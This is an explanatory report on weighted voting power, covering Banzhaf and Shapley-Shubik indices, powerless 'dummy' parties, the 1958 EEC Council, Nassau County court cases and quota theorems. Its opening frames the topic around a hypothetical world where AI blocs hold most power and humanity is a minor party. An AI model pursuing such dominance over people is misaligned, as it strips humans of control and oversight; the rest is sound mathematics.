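# Parties with voting weight but no power: Luxembourg in the 1958 EEC Council and humans among AI blocs

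## Voting weight and voting power

In weighted voting, participants hold different numbers of votes. Shareholders vote this way at company meetings, and so do member states in some international bodies, such as the International Monetary Fund. A participant's share of the votes can differ greatly from its share of the power, and a participant may even hold votes that can never change a result. The standard example is Luxembourg, which had 1 of the 17 votes in the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community but could not affect any outcome under the Council's main voting rule.

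Suppose AI systems held most of the usable power in the world and acted in a few large blocs, with humanity as one more party holding a small share. Which divisions of power among the blocs and which decision thresholds would leave humanity without influence, and which rules would give it some?

### Two votes out of 100

A party is any actor that casts all its votes the same way, such as a state or a group of legislators who always vote together. Its weight is the number of votes it holds. A coalition is any set of parties acting together. Parties that vote yes on the same bill form one even if they dislike one another and have made no pact. The quota is the total weight a coalition needs to win, and a coalition that falls short of it is losing. Felsenthal and Machover avoid the term "coalition" in their survey of the theory, *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), because it suggests a standing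 alliance, but most of the literature uses it.

Under a simple majority rule, a coalition wins with more than half of the total weight, so if there are 100 votes, the quota is 51. If three parties, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, the usual shorthand is [51; 49, 49, 2], with the quota first. No party can win alone. A and B together have 98 votes, and either of them with C has exactly 51, so any two parties can win. C is therefore in the same position as A and B.

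A party is pivotal for a coalition if adding that party turns the coalition from losing to winning. C, with its 2 votes, is pivotal for A alone and for B alone.

Now suppose four parties hold 34, 33, 30 and 3 votes, again with a quota of 51. Any two of the three larger parties have at least 63 votes and win. One larger party together with the smallest has at most 37 and loses. The smallest party's 3 votes therefore never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A party that is pivotal for no coalition is called a dummy. This dummy has more votes than C had in the first example, where C's 2 votes gave it as much power as a party with 49.

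Larger parties can also have less power than their weight suggests. Airiau's lecture slides, *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, give the example [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1] under the heading "Weights may be deceptive". The party with 1 vote is a dummy because no combination of the others has exactly 9 votes. The party with 4 votes has no more influence than the parties with 3, since any of these three can win with the party of 7, and without that party all three must combine to win.

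### Two ways of measuring power

The Banzhaf measure is the fraction of all coalitions of the other parties for which a given party is pivotal. With n parties there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the others, counting the empty one, so the formula for a party i is:

**Banzhaf measure of i = (number of coalitions without i for which i is pivotal) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹**

In the first vote, the coalitions open to C are the empty one, A alone, B alone, and A with B. C is pivotal for two of these four, so it scores 1/2, as do A and B. In the second vote, each party can join eight coalitions of the others. The party with 34 votes is pivotal for four of them: the party with 33 alone, the party with 30 alone, and each of these with the party with 3. It therefore scores 4/8, or 1/2, as do the parties with 33 and 30. The coalitions open to the smallest party have weights of 0, 30, 33, 34, 63, 64, 67 and 97. Its score is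 0/8 because adding its 3 votes doesn't raise any of them from below 51 to 51 or more.

The Shapley-Shubik index starts from orders of joining instead. The parties line up in some order and join one after another, and the pivotal party is the one whose weight first brings the running total up to the quota. The index is the fraction of all orders in which a given party does this. With s for the number of parties in a coalition S, and "!" for the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), the formula is:

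**Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, taken over every coalition S for which i is pivotal**

The numerator counts the orders in which the members of S come first, then i, then everyone else. There are s! ways to arrange the parties before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The denominator, n!, is the total number of orders.

Three parties can join a coalition in six orders. *Voting power*, an online introduction to the indices, lists them for the weights 49, 49 and 2, and in each one the second party to join completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3. The formula gives the same score, since C is pivotal for two coalitions of one party and each contributes 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or 1/6. In the second vote there are 24 orders. The pivotal party is always the second of the three larger ones to join, regardless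 of when the party with 3 votes joins. The larger parties are pivotal in eight orders each and score 1/3, and the smallest scores 0.

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, an article on competing definitions of power, describes the index as a participant's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition, meaning one that would no longer win if any member left. This description is exact when every voter has one vote, but slightly imprecise when weights are unequal. If the party with 3 votes joins first, then the party with 34, then the party with 33, the last party completes a winning coalition, but that coalition isn't minimal because it would still win without the party with 3 votes.

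Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of voting power. The Banzhaf measure captures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index is based on a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Because the prize is fixed, Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1, and they don't show how much influence the voters have in total. Felsenthal and Machover compare three equal voters under simple majority and under unanimity. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each voter 1/3 in both cases, but the Banzhaf measure gives each voter 1/2 under majority and 1/4 under unanimity, because under unanimity a voter can change the result only when the other two both vote yes.

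The Banzhaf index is each party's Banzhaf measure divided by the total for all parties. Its values match the Shapley-Shubik scores in the two votes above, but not in general. In [51; 50, 25, 25], the large party has 3/5 of the total on the Banzhaf index and 2/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf index can also mislead when the voting rule changes. *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject by Felsenthal and Machover (2004), takes a body of four voters with quota 3 and weights 1, 1, 1 and 0, then raises the fourth voter's weight to 1. The first voter gains influence, as its Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but its relative share falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the total doubles.

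A dummy scores zero under both formulas because they count only coalitions for which the party is pivotal, and a dummy has none. Conversely, a party that scores zero under either formula is a dummy, because every pivotal coalition adds a positive amount to the score.

A common objection to the Banzhaf measure does not affect the score of a dummy, a party that is pivotal for no coalition. The measure counts all coalitions equally, which amounts to assuming that every party tosses a fair coin, and real parties do not vote like that. Max Albert has argued that the underlying principle, which assigns equal probabilities where one has no information, is unsound. Felsenthal and Machover reply that it is safe when the possible cases are finite in number and clearly distinct, as they are in a vote. Other probabilities would change the score of a party with some power, but a dummy's chance of being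 pivotal is zero whichever coalitions are likely.

A party that cannot help to pass a proposal also cannot help to block one. Suppose a proposal has enough yes votes to pass, and one party in favour switches to no. This blocks the proposal only if the remaining yes votes fall short of the quota. In that case the party is pivotal, and a dummy is never pivotal. In the second vote above, the party with 3 votes and any one larger party together hold at most 37 votes, so if only those two vote no, the proposal still has at least 63.

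For parties that do have power, the two abilities can be very unequal. The sociologist James Coleman defined them separately in 1971. A party's power to prevent action is the chance that it could have reversed the outcome by changing its vote, given that a proposal passed. Its power to initiate action is the same chance given that a proposal failed. If three voters must agree unanimously, each has a power to prevent action of 1 but a power to initiate action of only 1/7. Felsenthal and Machover show that each quantity is the Banzhaf measure divided by a positive number that depends on how often proposals pass, so both are zero when the Banzhaf measure is zero.

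A dummy may still look successful. If all parties vote at random, the party with 3 votes ends up on the winning side by luck in 8 of the 16 possible divisions, compared with 12 for each of the larger parties. A record of favourable outcomes is therefore weak evidence of power.

### Null players, dummies and dictators

Strict game-theoretic usage distinguishes null players from dummy players, though most writers use one term for both. A null player adds nothing to any coalition, while a dummy player adds exactly what it could obtain alone. Every null player is also a dummy player, since it obtains nothing alone and adds nothing to others.

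The other case is the dictator, a party that wins alone and without which nobody wins. If A and B in the first example merged, the vote would become [51; 98, 2]. The merged party would have all the power, but it would be a dummy player by the strict definition, because joining C would add nothing to the win it already has alone. C, which had as much power as any other party before the merger, would become a null player.

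*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), a study of the Council case, sets out this distinction and observes that writers on voting power often say "dummy player" when they mean a null player. This report follows the common usage because it is more convenient. A dummy here is a party that is not pivotal for any coalition, so a dictator does not count as one.

### Where the idea came from

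Politicians worried about the gap between votes and power before mathematicians did. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that the large states would have more than their share of power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc, and he made a rough attempt to measure the effect. Weight and power can differ, as he thought, but they hardly differ in his example. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that with his thirteen delegations, which ranged from 1 to 10 seats in a house of 65, each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its seats. A party with a small weight is therefore not always a dummy, because its power also depends on how the other weights combine.

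The formal concept goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which noted that a player may belong to no minimal winning coalition. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* points out that they gave such a player no name. A player belongs to no minimal winning coalition exactly when it is never pivotal. If a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one, the members that the coalition does not need can leave one by one until it is minimal, and that party must remain because the coalition would lose without it. In the second vote, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs of larger parties.

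Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first systematic measure in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which removes the part of success that is due to luck. In 1952 he doubled this figure, producing what is now called the Banzhaf measure. The mainstream literature on voting power hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s, and several later writers rediscovered his ideas independently.

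Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used game theory to measure voting power. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) applied Shapley's earlier formula for the value of a game to legislatures and committees, including the United States Congress. It treated power as a share of a prize that the winners divide, and for years most scholars thought this was the only way to understand voting power. Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions do not work this way, because a law has consequences of its own that the majority passing it cannot divide up at will.

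John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, developed his measure in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's. The Supreme Court had recently required that each person's vote be as nearly equal in worth as possible, and some local governments hoped to comply by giving representatives of larger districts more votes instead of redrawing the boundaries. Banzhaf argued that votes in proportion to population do not give power in proportion to population. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome by switching sides. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968), a later article on presidential elections, states the measure as a fraction of all combinations and stresses that it describes the power built into the rules, while what a voter achieves in a given election depends on much else.

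By then New York's highest court had taken up his argument. Ruling on two weighted voting plans for county boards, it warned that such a plan could leave some small towns "incapable of affecting any legislative determinations at all". The judges said that neither reading the plans nor practical experience with them would show whether this had happened, and they told the boards to produce a mathematical analysis.

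## Testing whether a party can ever change the outcome

With a quota of q, a party of weight h is pivotal for a coalition when the coalition's own weight is less than q, but no more than h short of it:

**q − h ≤ weight of the coalition < q**

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) uses this inequality to study parties that split their votes between several identities. The inequality also gives a test for dummies, which checks every total that the other parties can form. The party has some power if any of these totals is at least q − h but less than q, and is a dummy if none is.

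When all weights are whole numbers, the window contains h possible totals, from q − h to q − 1. A party with 1 vote therefore has power only if the others can reach exactly q − 1, while a party with 20 votes has power if they can reach any of 20 totals. This makes small parties more likely to be dummies, but the result also depends on the gaps between the totals the others can form. In the earlier example [51; 34, 33, 30, 3], the window for the smallest party runs from 48 to 50, and the others cannot form any total between 34 and 63. With the same quota and other weights, that party would need 17 votes to have any power.

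Testing one party can settle the question for others. Mason and Parsley (2011) point out in *A Geometric and Combinatorial View of Weighted Voting* that a heavier party can replace a lighter one in any winning coalition without making it lose. So if a lighter party is ever pivotal, every heavier party is also pivotal in some coalition. It follows that if one party is a dummy, so is every party with the same weight or less.

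### The 1958 Council

In the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. The Council needed at least 12 of the 17 votes to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. In shorthand, the rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

Luxembourg's window contains a single number, 11. The other five states all had an even number of votes, so their total was always even, and Luxembourg was a dummy. The full list of totals shows how the 32 coalitions of the other five fall on either side of the window:

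| Total votes of the coalition | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coalitions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A decision needed 12 votes. A coalition with 10 votes still lost if Luxembourg added its one vote, and a coalition with 12 won without it. The Council would have reached the same decisions if Luxembourg had held no votes.

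For France, the window runs from 8 to 11. Leaving Luxembourg aside for a moment, five coalitions fall inside it:

- West Germany and Italy, with 8 votes
- West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, with 8
- Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, with 8
- West Germany, Italy and Belgium, with 10
- West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, with 10

Adding Luxembourg to any of these coalitions gives 9 or 11 votes, which is inside the window, so France is pivotal for 10 coalitions out of 32. West Germany and Italy have the same weight as France, so each is also pivotal for 10. For Belgium, the window contains only 10 and 11. The other states reach 10 when two of the three large states join the Netherlands, which can happen in three ways, and 11 when Luxembourg joins as well. Belgium is therefore pivotal for 6 coalitions, and so is the Netherlands, which has the same weight.

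The Shapley-Shubik index uses the same coalitions but gives each a weight that depends on its size. Of the 10 coalitions for which France is pivotal, one has two members, five have three and four have four. Six parties can join in 720 orders. A coalition of two or three members accounts for 12 of these (2! × 3! or 3! × 2!), and a coalition of four accounts for 24 (4! × 1!). France is therefore pivotal in 12 + 60 + 96 = 168 orders and scores 168/720, or 0.233. Belgium has three coalitions of three members and three of four, so it is pivotal in 36 + 72 = 108 orders and scores 0.15.

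| State | Votes | Share of votes | Pivotal coalitions (of 32) | Banzhaf measure | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 0.3125 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 0.1875 | 0.15 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Shapley-Shubik index, the large states' share of power is almost exactly their share of the votes. Belgium and the Netherlands have more power than their share of the votes, and their combined excess is roughly Luxembourg's share of the votes.

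Felsenthal and Machover arrive at the same Banzhaf measures and explain what they would mean to someone buying votes. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about how the members will vote. If one member offers to sell you its vote, the most you should pay, in millions of pounds, is that member's Banzhaf measure. In the 1958 Council, a French vote would be worth up to £312,500, a Belgian vote up to £187,500, and Luxembourg's vote nothing.

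### Nassau County

Luxembourg had the fewest votes in the Council, but a dummy can be much larger. Textbooks often illustrate this with the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, a suburban county in New York. They give the board of 1964 a total of 115 votes and a quota of 58:

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 31 each |
| Oyster Bay | 28 |
| North Hempstead | 21 |
| Long Beach | 2 |
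| Glen Cove | 2 |

North Hempstead can change the outcome only when the other members voting yes hold between 37 and 57 votes. This never happens, because any two of the three largest members have at least 59 votes, while one of them together with Long Beach and Glen Cove has at most 35. North Hempstead is therefore a dummy despite having 18% of the votes. Long Beach and Glen Cove have less weight, so they must be dummies too. The three together hold 25 votes, or 22% of the total, and the three largest members share all the power equally.

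Banzhaf argued against such boards in his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. Macmillan's student reading list, *Suggested Readings*, describes the article as using his index to show that Nassau County's system was unfair. On the textbook figures, some county residents had representatives who scored zero on the index.

However, the textbook figures do not fit the court records. They give Hempstead 62 of 115 votes, or 54%, so with a quota of 58 its supervisors would have had enough votes to pass anything. According to *Franklin v. Krause*, a ruling by a New York trial judge (Pittoni, 1972), the board's old rule gave each town or city one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants, ignoring fractions, but no town could cast more than 50% of the votes. In *Franklin v. Mandeville*, the state's highest court put Hempstead's share at 49.6% and said that its supervisors could not form a majority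 (Gibson, 1970).

These facts fit together if Hempstead's population entitled it to 72 votes, which would make the county's total 125. Half of 125, rounded down, is 62, or 31 votes for each supervisor, and 62 is exactly 49.6% of 125. If this inference is right, a majority was 63 votes, not 58.

The higher quota changes the result. In [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2], the two Hempstead supervisors are one vote short, and any other member can supply it. Glen Cove is pivotal for three of the 32 coalitions of other members: the two Hempstead supervisors together, and either one of them with Oyster Bay and Long Beach. Long Beach is also pivotal for three, and North Hempstead for seven. The textbook example's arithmetic is still correct, but it is doubtful that any member of the real board was a dummy.

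### What the courts did

New York's highest court had earlier worried about small towns without power, but when it struck down Nassau County's plan in 1970, it was concerned about the largest town, Hempstead. Hempstead had 57% of the county's people but less than half of the votes, and the 50% limit would have kept it below a majority however much it grew. The court let the board continue under the old plan until the 1970 census results were available.

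The board adopted a new plan in 1972 with the help of a computer analysis. The law defined a supervisor's voting power as the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote. It required every town and city to have some of that power, and each one's share to approximate its share of the population. The plan was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2], meaning that a measure needed 71 of the 130 votes to pass.

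The board needed a quota above 66, the ordinary majority of its 130 votes. With a quota of 66, the three smaller members would have been dummies under the window test, because any two of the three largest members would have won with at least 67 votes, and one of them with all three smaller members would have lost with at most 63. With a quota of 71, the two Hempstead supervisors had 70 votes together and needed one more member, so even Glen Cove's 2 votes could decide the outcome. Glen Cove and Long Beach were each pivotal for three coalitions, which gave each city 5.6% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, although Long Beach had only 2.3% of the population and Glen Cove 1.8%.

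Pittoni rejected the plan. Hempstead now had a majority of both the people and the votes, but it still could not pass a measure alone, and the two small cities had more power than their populations justified. He quoted Ralph Caso, the county executive who had vetoed the plan, complaining of "the mathematical gyrations necessary to preserve some effective voting power" for the smaller members. If a town with most of the people can always decide the outcome, every other member is a dummy, so the county could not give Hempstead a working majority and still leave the others some power.

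The state's highest court reversed Pittoni's ruling in 1973 and upheld the plan. Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, recounts that the judges openly changed their position, saying that the law had become less strict about exact equality in local government. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the following year. Neaher, ruling for a federal appeals court, relied on that dismissal to uphold the board's next plan, from 1982. Its weights were 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6, with a quota of 65. Glen Cove, with 6 votes, was nearly a dummy. It was pivotal for only one coalition, made up of Hempstead's presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach, which had 59 votes.

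A federal judge, Arthur Spatt, declared Nassau County's weighted voting system unconstitutional in 1993, according to the county's charter (Nassau County, 2010). The complaint in that case, *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (E.D.N.Y. 1993), attributed the voting method to Banzhaf, whose article had attacked the board's weighted voting. The six-member board lasted until 1996. The legislature that replaced it had 19 members from single-member districts, according to the New York case *Yatauro v Mangano*.

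Other New York courts were wary of weighted voting. According to *Morris v. Board of Supervisors of Herkimer County*, most judges who ruled on such plans approved them only as a temporary measure. Judge Cardamone, who decided that case, raised an objection that no choice of weights could answer. He asked whether a legislator with 45 votes could make nine times as many speeches and telephone calls as a colleague with 5, and whether committees should use the same weights.

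### How hard the test is

Six parties are easy to check by hand, but each new party doubles the number of coalitions. With 20 parties there are 524,288 coalitions to check, and with 60 there are about 576 quadrillion, which would take a computer about 18 years at a billion coalitions per second.

A much faster method is available when the weights are small whole numbers. Many coalitions have the same total, and the test depends only on which totals are possible. The method starts with a list that contains only 0. For each of the other parties in turn, it adds the party's weight to every total already on the list and extends the list with any new totals below the quota. This is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and reuses the results of each stage.

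For Luxembourg, the list starts with 0. France adds 4, and West Germany adds 8. Italy adds nothing, because the only new total, 12, reaches the quota. Belgium adds 2, 6 and 10, and the Netherlands adds nothing new. The final list is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which does not include 11.

The list never has more than q entries, so n parties require at most about n × q additions. For 60 parties and a quota of 10,000, that is 600,000 additions, which a computer can do in well under a second. Recording how many coalitions produce each total also gives the Banzhaf measure. The Shapley-Shubik index requires separate counts for coalitions of different sizes. Aziz and colleagues trace a related method, based on generating functions, to Mann and Shapley in 1962, and note that it saves time but needs more storage.

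The shortcut fails when the weights are very large numbers with no convenient pattern, because each extra digit can make the list ten times longer. Aziz and colleagues show that the difficulty is fundamental by connecting the test to the partition problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

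The construction turns any such set into a weighted vote by multiplying each number by 8 and giving the results to the large parties as weights. It adds one small party with 2 votes and sets the quota at half the large parties' combined weight plus 2. The small party's window then begins at exactly half the large parties' weight. Any group of large parties has a total that is a multiple of 8, so the only total that can fall in the window is exactly half. The small party therefore has power exactly when the original numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

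The numbers 1, 2 and 3 split evenly because 1 + 2 = 3. They give the vote [26; 24, 16, 8, 2], in which the party with 2 votes can change the outcome only if some of the other parties total 24 or 25. One party has 24 votes by itself, so the small party has power. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 have the same sum but don't split evenly. They give [26; 32, 8, 8, 2], where the other parties can total 16 or 32 but nothing in between, so the small party is a dummy.

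A fast method for finding dummies in every weighted vote would therefore also solve every partition problem. No one has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. It is also easier to verify that a party has power than that it is a dummy. A single coalition for which the party is pivotal proves that it has power, and anyone can check this by addition, while proving that it is a dummy requires ruling out every coalition.

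Random sampling cannot prove that a party never changes the outcome. Aziz and colleagues list it among the practical ways to estimate power when an exact count would take too long, and it works well for parties with a fair amount of power. But if a party is pivotal for none of 1,000 randomly chosen coalitions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its Banzhaf measure is below about 0.3%. The party could still be pivotal for a few coalitions that the sample missed.

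A short argument can often replace the search. If all the other weights are multiples of some number, so are all their totals. The other five EEC members had even weights, so they could never total 11, the only total that Luxembourg's one vote would have raised to the required 12. Small parties may also be powerless when a few large parties are close in size, because any two large parties can win together but none can win with only the small parties. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, found an example at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where groups of countries elect a director who casts all their votes as a bloc. In one group, Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. Leech assumed that the group decided by simple majority, which required 46,495 votes. Spain and all five Central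 American countries had only 40,040, while Venezuela and Mexico had 52,949 without them. The five countries were therefore dummies, and the other three had equal power.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to infer power from vote shares. By that measure, Luxembourg seemed overrepresented in the 1958 Council. Leech points out that it had one vote for 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million. He credits Brams and Affuso with first noticing, in 1985, that Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. By then the voting rule had been out of use for more than a decade. Leech adds that a major 1997 book on the Council discussed power indices without mentioning it.

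Rounding the weights can also give the wrong answer. Multiplying all the weights and the quota by the same positive number is safe, as Mason and Parsley note, because it leaves the winning coalitions unchanged. Rounding moves each weight by a different proportion. Leech's other IMF example shows how little it takes. The Nordic and Baltic group had these votes:

| Country | Votes | Rounded to thousands |
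|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 24,205 | 24 |
| Norway | 16,967 | 17 |
| Denmark | 16,678 | 17 |
| Finland | 12,888 | 13 |
| Lithuania | 1,692 | 2 |
| Latvia | 1,518 | 2 |
| Iceland | 1,426 | 1 |
| Estonia | 902 | 1 |

A simple majority was 38,139 votes, so Estonia could change the outcome only if the other members of a coalition had between 37,237 and 38,138. Sweden and Finland together had 37,093, which was 144 below that range. Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Latvia and Lithuania had 38,281, enough to win without Estonia. No other coalition came as close to the range, so Estonia was a dummy. With the rounded weights, the total is 77 and a majority is 39. Sweden, Finland and Iceland then have 38, so Estonia appears to have power it did not have.

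Another error is to treat parties as independent when they always vote together. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up Banzhaf measures to find the power of an alliance. In the 1958 Council, the measures of France, West Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. If the three had always voted as a bloc, they would have been one party with 10 votes and a measure of 0.75. Forming a bloc changes the set of coalitions, so the test has to be redone. For example, if the two Hempstead supervisors had always voted together under the 1972 plan, they would have had 70 votes against a quota of 71. Nothing could have passed without them, and each of the other four members would have had the same power, whether it held 32 votes or 2.

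Finally, it is easy to confuse "at least" with "more than". A coalition needed at least 12 votes to win. Someone who read the rule as "more than 12" would set the quota at 13 and conclude that Luxembourg's vote changes the outcome when the other states in the coalition have 12 votes, instead of 11. Four coalitions of the other states have exactly 12 votes: the three large states together, and each pair of large states with Belgium and the Netherlands. The misreading would wrongly give Luxembourg a Banzhaf measure of 4/32, or 1/8, instead of zero.

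## Finding the quotas that leave a small party without power

The window test checks one quota at a time, but the same inequality can also give every quota at which a party is a dummy. For a party of weight h, it can be rearranged to put the quota q in the middle:

**weight of the coalition < q ≤ weight of the coalition + h**

With whole-number weights, a party with h votes has power at the h quotas just above each total that the other parties can form. If the others can total 10, for example, a party with 3 votes has power at quotas of 11, 12 and 13. The quotas at which it has no power lie in gaps wider than h between consecutive totals. In each such gap, the party is a dummy at every quota more than h above the lower total and no higher than the upper one.

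In the 1958 Council, the other five states could form every even total from 0 to 16. Luxembourg's single vote therefore gave it power only at the quota immediately above each of these totals. It would have been pivotal at every odd quota from 1 to 17, and it was a dummy at every even one. The quotas around the actual figure of 12 show how much a single vote mattered:

| Quota | Total the others must reach | Coalitions with that total (of 32) | Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure |
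|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 6 | 0.1875 |
| 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 12 | 4 | 0.125 |

At any odd quota, Luxembourg would have had exactly as much power as Belgium, which had twice as many votes. A losing coalition that includes neither of them has an even total, so it falls short of an odd quota by an odd number of votes. If Belgium's 2 votes are enough for it to win, it is short by exactly 1, and Luxembourg's 1 vote would also be enough.

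*Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) studies parties that have different weights but equal power. One of its cases is the Communauté des bords de Vire, through which three municipalities in Normandy cooperated from 1992 to 2005. Pont-Hébert had 7 seats, La Meauffe had 5 and Rampan had 3. The two larger municipalities could total 0, 5, 7 or 12 seats. At quotas of 4, 5, 11 and 12, adding Rampan's 3 seats would never have turned a losing total into a winning one, so Rampan would have been a dummy. French law requires such bodies to decide by simple majority, which meant 8 of the 15 seats. At that quota any two municipalities could win, so all three had equal power.

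### A test that covers every quota

The list of possible totals can become very long, but there is a quick way to find out whether any quota makes a party a dummy. Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues, in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, prove the following theorem:

**Some quota makes a party a dummy exactly when there is a rival that outweighs the party and everyone smaller than that rival put together.**

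Suppose first that such a rival exists, with weight b, and that the quota is b. Any party of weight b or more can then win alone. All the lighter parties together, including the small party, have less than b and lose. A coalition therefore wins exactly when it contains a party of weight b or more, so the small party makes no difference.

Now suppose that there is no such rival. Each rival then weighs at most h plus the combined weight of all the smaller rivals. The party has power at every quota if the totals its rivals can form never have a gap wider than h, which we can show by adding the rivals one at a time, from lightest to heaviest:

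1. Before any rival is on the list, the only total is 0. The lightest rival weighs at most h, so adding it leaves no gap wider than h.
2. Suppose that the list now runs from 0 to T, the combined weight of the rivals so far, with no gap wider than h. The next rival, with weight b, adds a copy of the whole list shifted up by b. This copy runs from b to T + b, and its gaps are no wider than before.
3. A wider gap could open only between T, where the old list ends, and b, where the copy begins. But b is at most T + h, so this gap is no wider than h either.

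Repeating the second and third steps for every rival gives a full list with no gap wider than h.

Suppose a party has 4 of 100 votes and its three rivals have 32 each. Every rival outweighs it, so the party is a dummy at some quotas. Combinations of its rivals can total 0, 32, 64 or 96 votes, so the party has no power at quotas from 5 to 32, from 37 to 64 and from 69 to 96. These are 84 of the 100 possible quotas, and they include a simple majority (51) and three quarters (75). The party does have power at two thirds (67).

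The same party is much safer against five rivals with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 36 votes:

| Rival's votes | The party plus all smaller rivals |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 32 | 32 |
| 36 | 64 |

No rival has more votes than the figure beside it, so the party has power at every quota. But it needs all 4 of its votes for this. The rivals' possible totals are the multiples of 4 from 0 to 96, so with only 3 votes the party would be a dummy whenever the quota was one of those multiples. Even with 4 votes, the party has little power. At a simple majority, it is pivotal for only 2 of the 32 possible coalitions of rivals: the rivals with 16 and 32 votes, and the rivals with 4, 8 and 36.

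A party is most at risk of having no power when its rivals' weights increase in large steps. In *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zick, Skopalik and Elkind use the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, where each party has one vote more than all the smaller parties combined. With these weights, every party except the largest is a dummy (a party without power) at some quotas. The party with 8 votes, for example, is a dummy when the quota is a multiple of 16.

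The largest party is never a dummy, because no other party has more votes. All the other parties can be dummies at the same quota. If one party has 5 votes and four others have 1 each, a quota of 5 leaves those four without power.

Once the weights are sorted, the test takes about one addition and one comparison per rival. Testing for a dummy at a particular quota is much harder, and can be as hard as the partition problem. Comparing quotas is harder still. Zuckerman and colleagues show that there is probably no fast general method for deciding which of two quotas gives a party more power, even if the quotas differ by a single vote. They study manipulation, and suggest that an election authority might look for a quota that deprives an extremist party of influence in parliament.

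### Counterparts above one half

The quota in the proof is the weight of a single rival, which may be far below half of the total. Such a low quota is impractical for most bodies, since two contradictory proposals could both pass. But every low quota has a counterpart above one half at which each party has the same power. If the total weight is W, the counterpart of a quota q is:

**W − q + 1**

If the total voting weight is W and a proposal needs q votes to pass, the counterpart quota is W − q + 1, the number of votes needed to block it. If a party's vote decides whether the yes side reaches q, it also decides whether the no side reaches W − q + 1. Each coalition for which the party is pivotal at one quota therefore matches one at the other, so the party's Banzhaf measure is the same at both. Béal and colleagues call the vote with the counterpart quota the dual game.

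If q is at most half of W, its counterpart is more than half. So if a party is a dummy at any quota, it is a dummy at some quota above half of W. For Luxembourg, the counterpart of 12 was 6. The four quotas that leave Rampan without power also form pairs, 4 with 12 and 5 with 11.

At a low quota given by the theorem, any one of the heavy parties can win alone. At its counterpart, a coalition needs all of the heavy parties, and together they can win without anyone else. Béal and colleagues describe another real case, the Union Technique de l'Electricité, a French association for electrical standards that divided its votes among five groups of members, with 35, 27, 22, 8 and 8 percent. The group with 22 percent outweighed the two smallest combined, so both of those would have been dummies at a quota of 22 and at its counterpart, 79.

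The association decided by simple majority, and at 51 percent the two smallest groups had some power. For instance, together with the largest group they had exactly 51 percent, just enough to pass a proposal. If the association had raised the threshold to 80 percent, the three larger groups could have passed any proposal with their combined 84 percent, but no proposal could have passed without all three of them. The two smallest groups would have lost their power, because their votes could never have changed the result. A higher threshold therefore does not necessarily protect small members.

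### Power averaged over all quotas

A party that has no power at some quotas has more than its share of the votes would suggest at others. Suppose someone picks the quota at random, with every whole number from 1 to W equally likely. Each coalition of the other parties gives our party power at exactly h of these W quotas. The chance that the party is pivotal for any particular coalition is therefore h/W. Averaging over all the coalitions gives the same figure for the Banzhaf measure:

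**expected Banzhaf measure at a random quota = h ÷ W**

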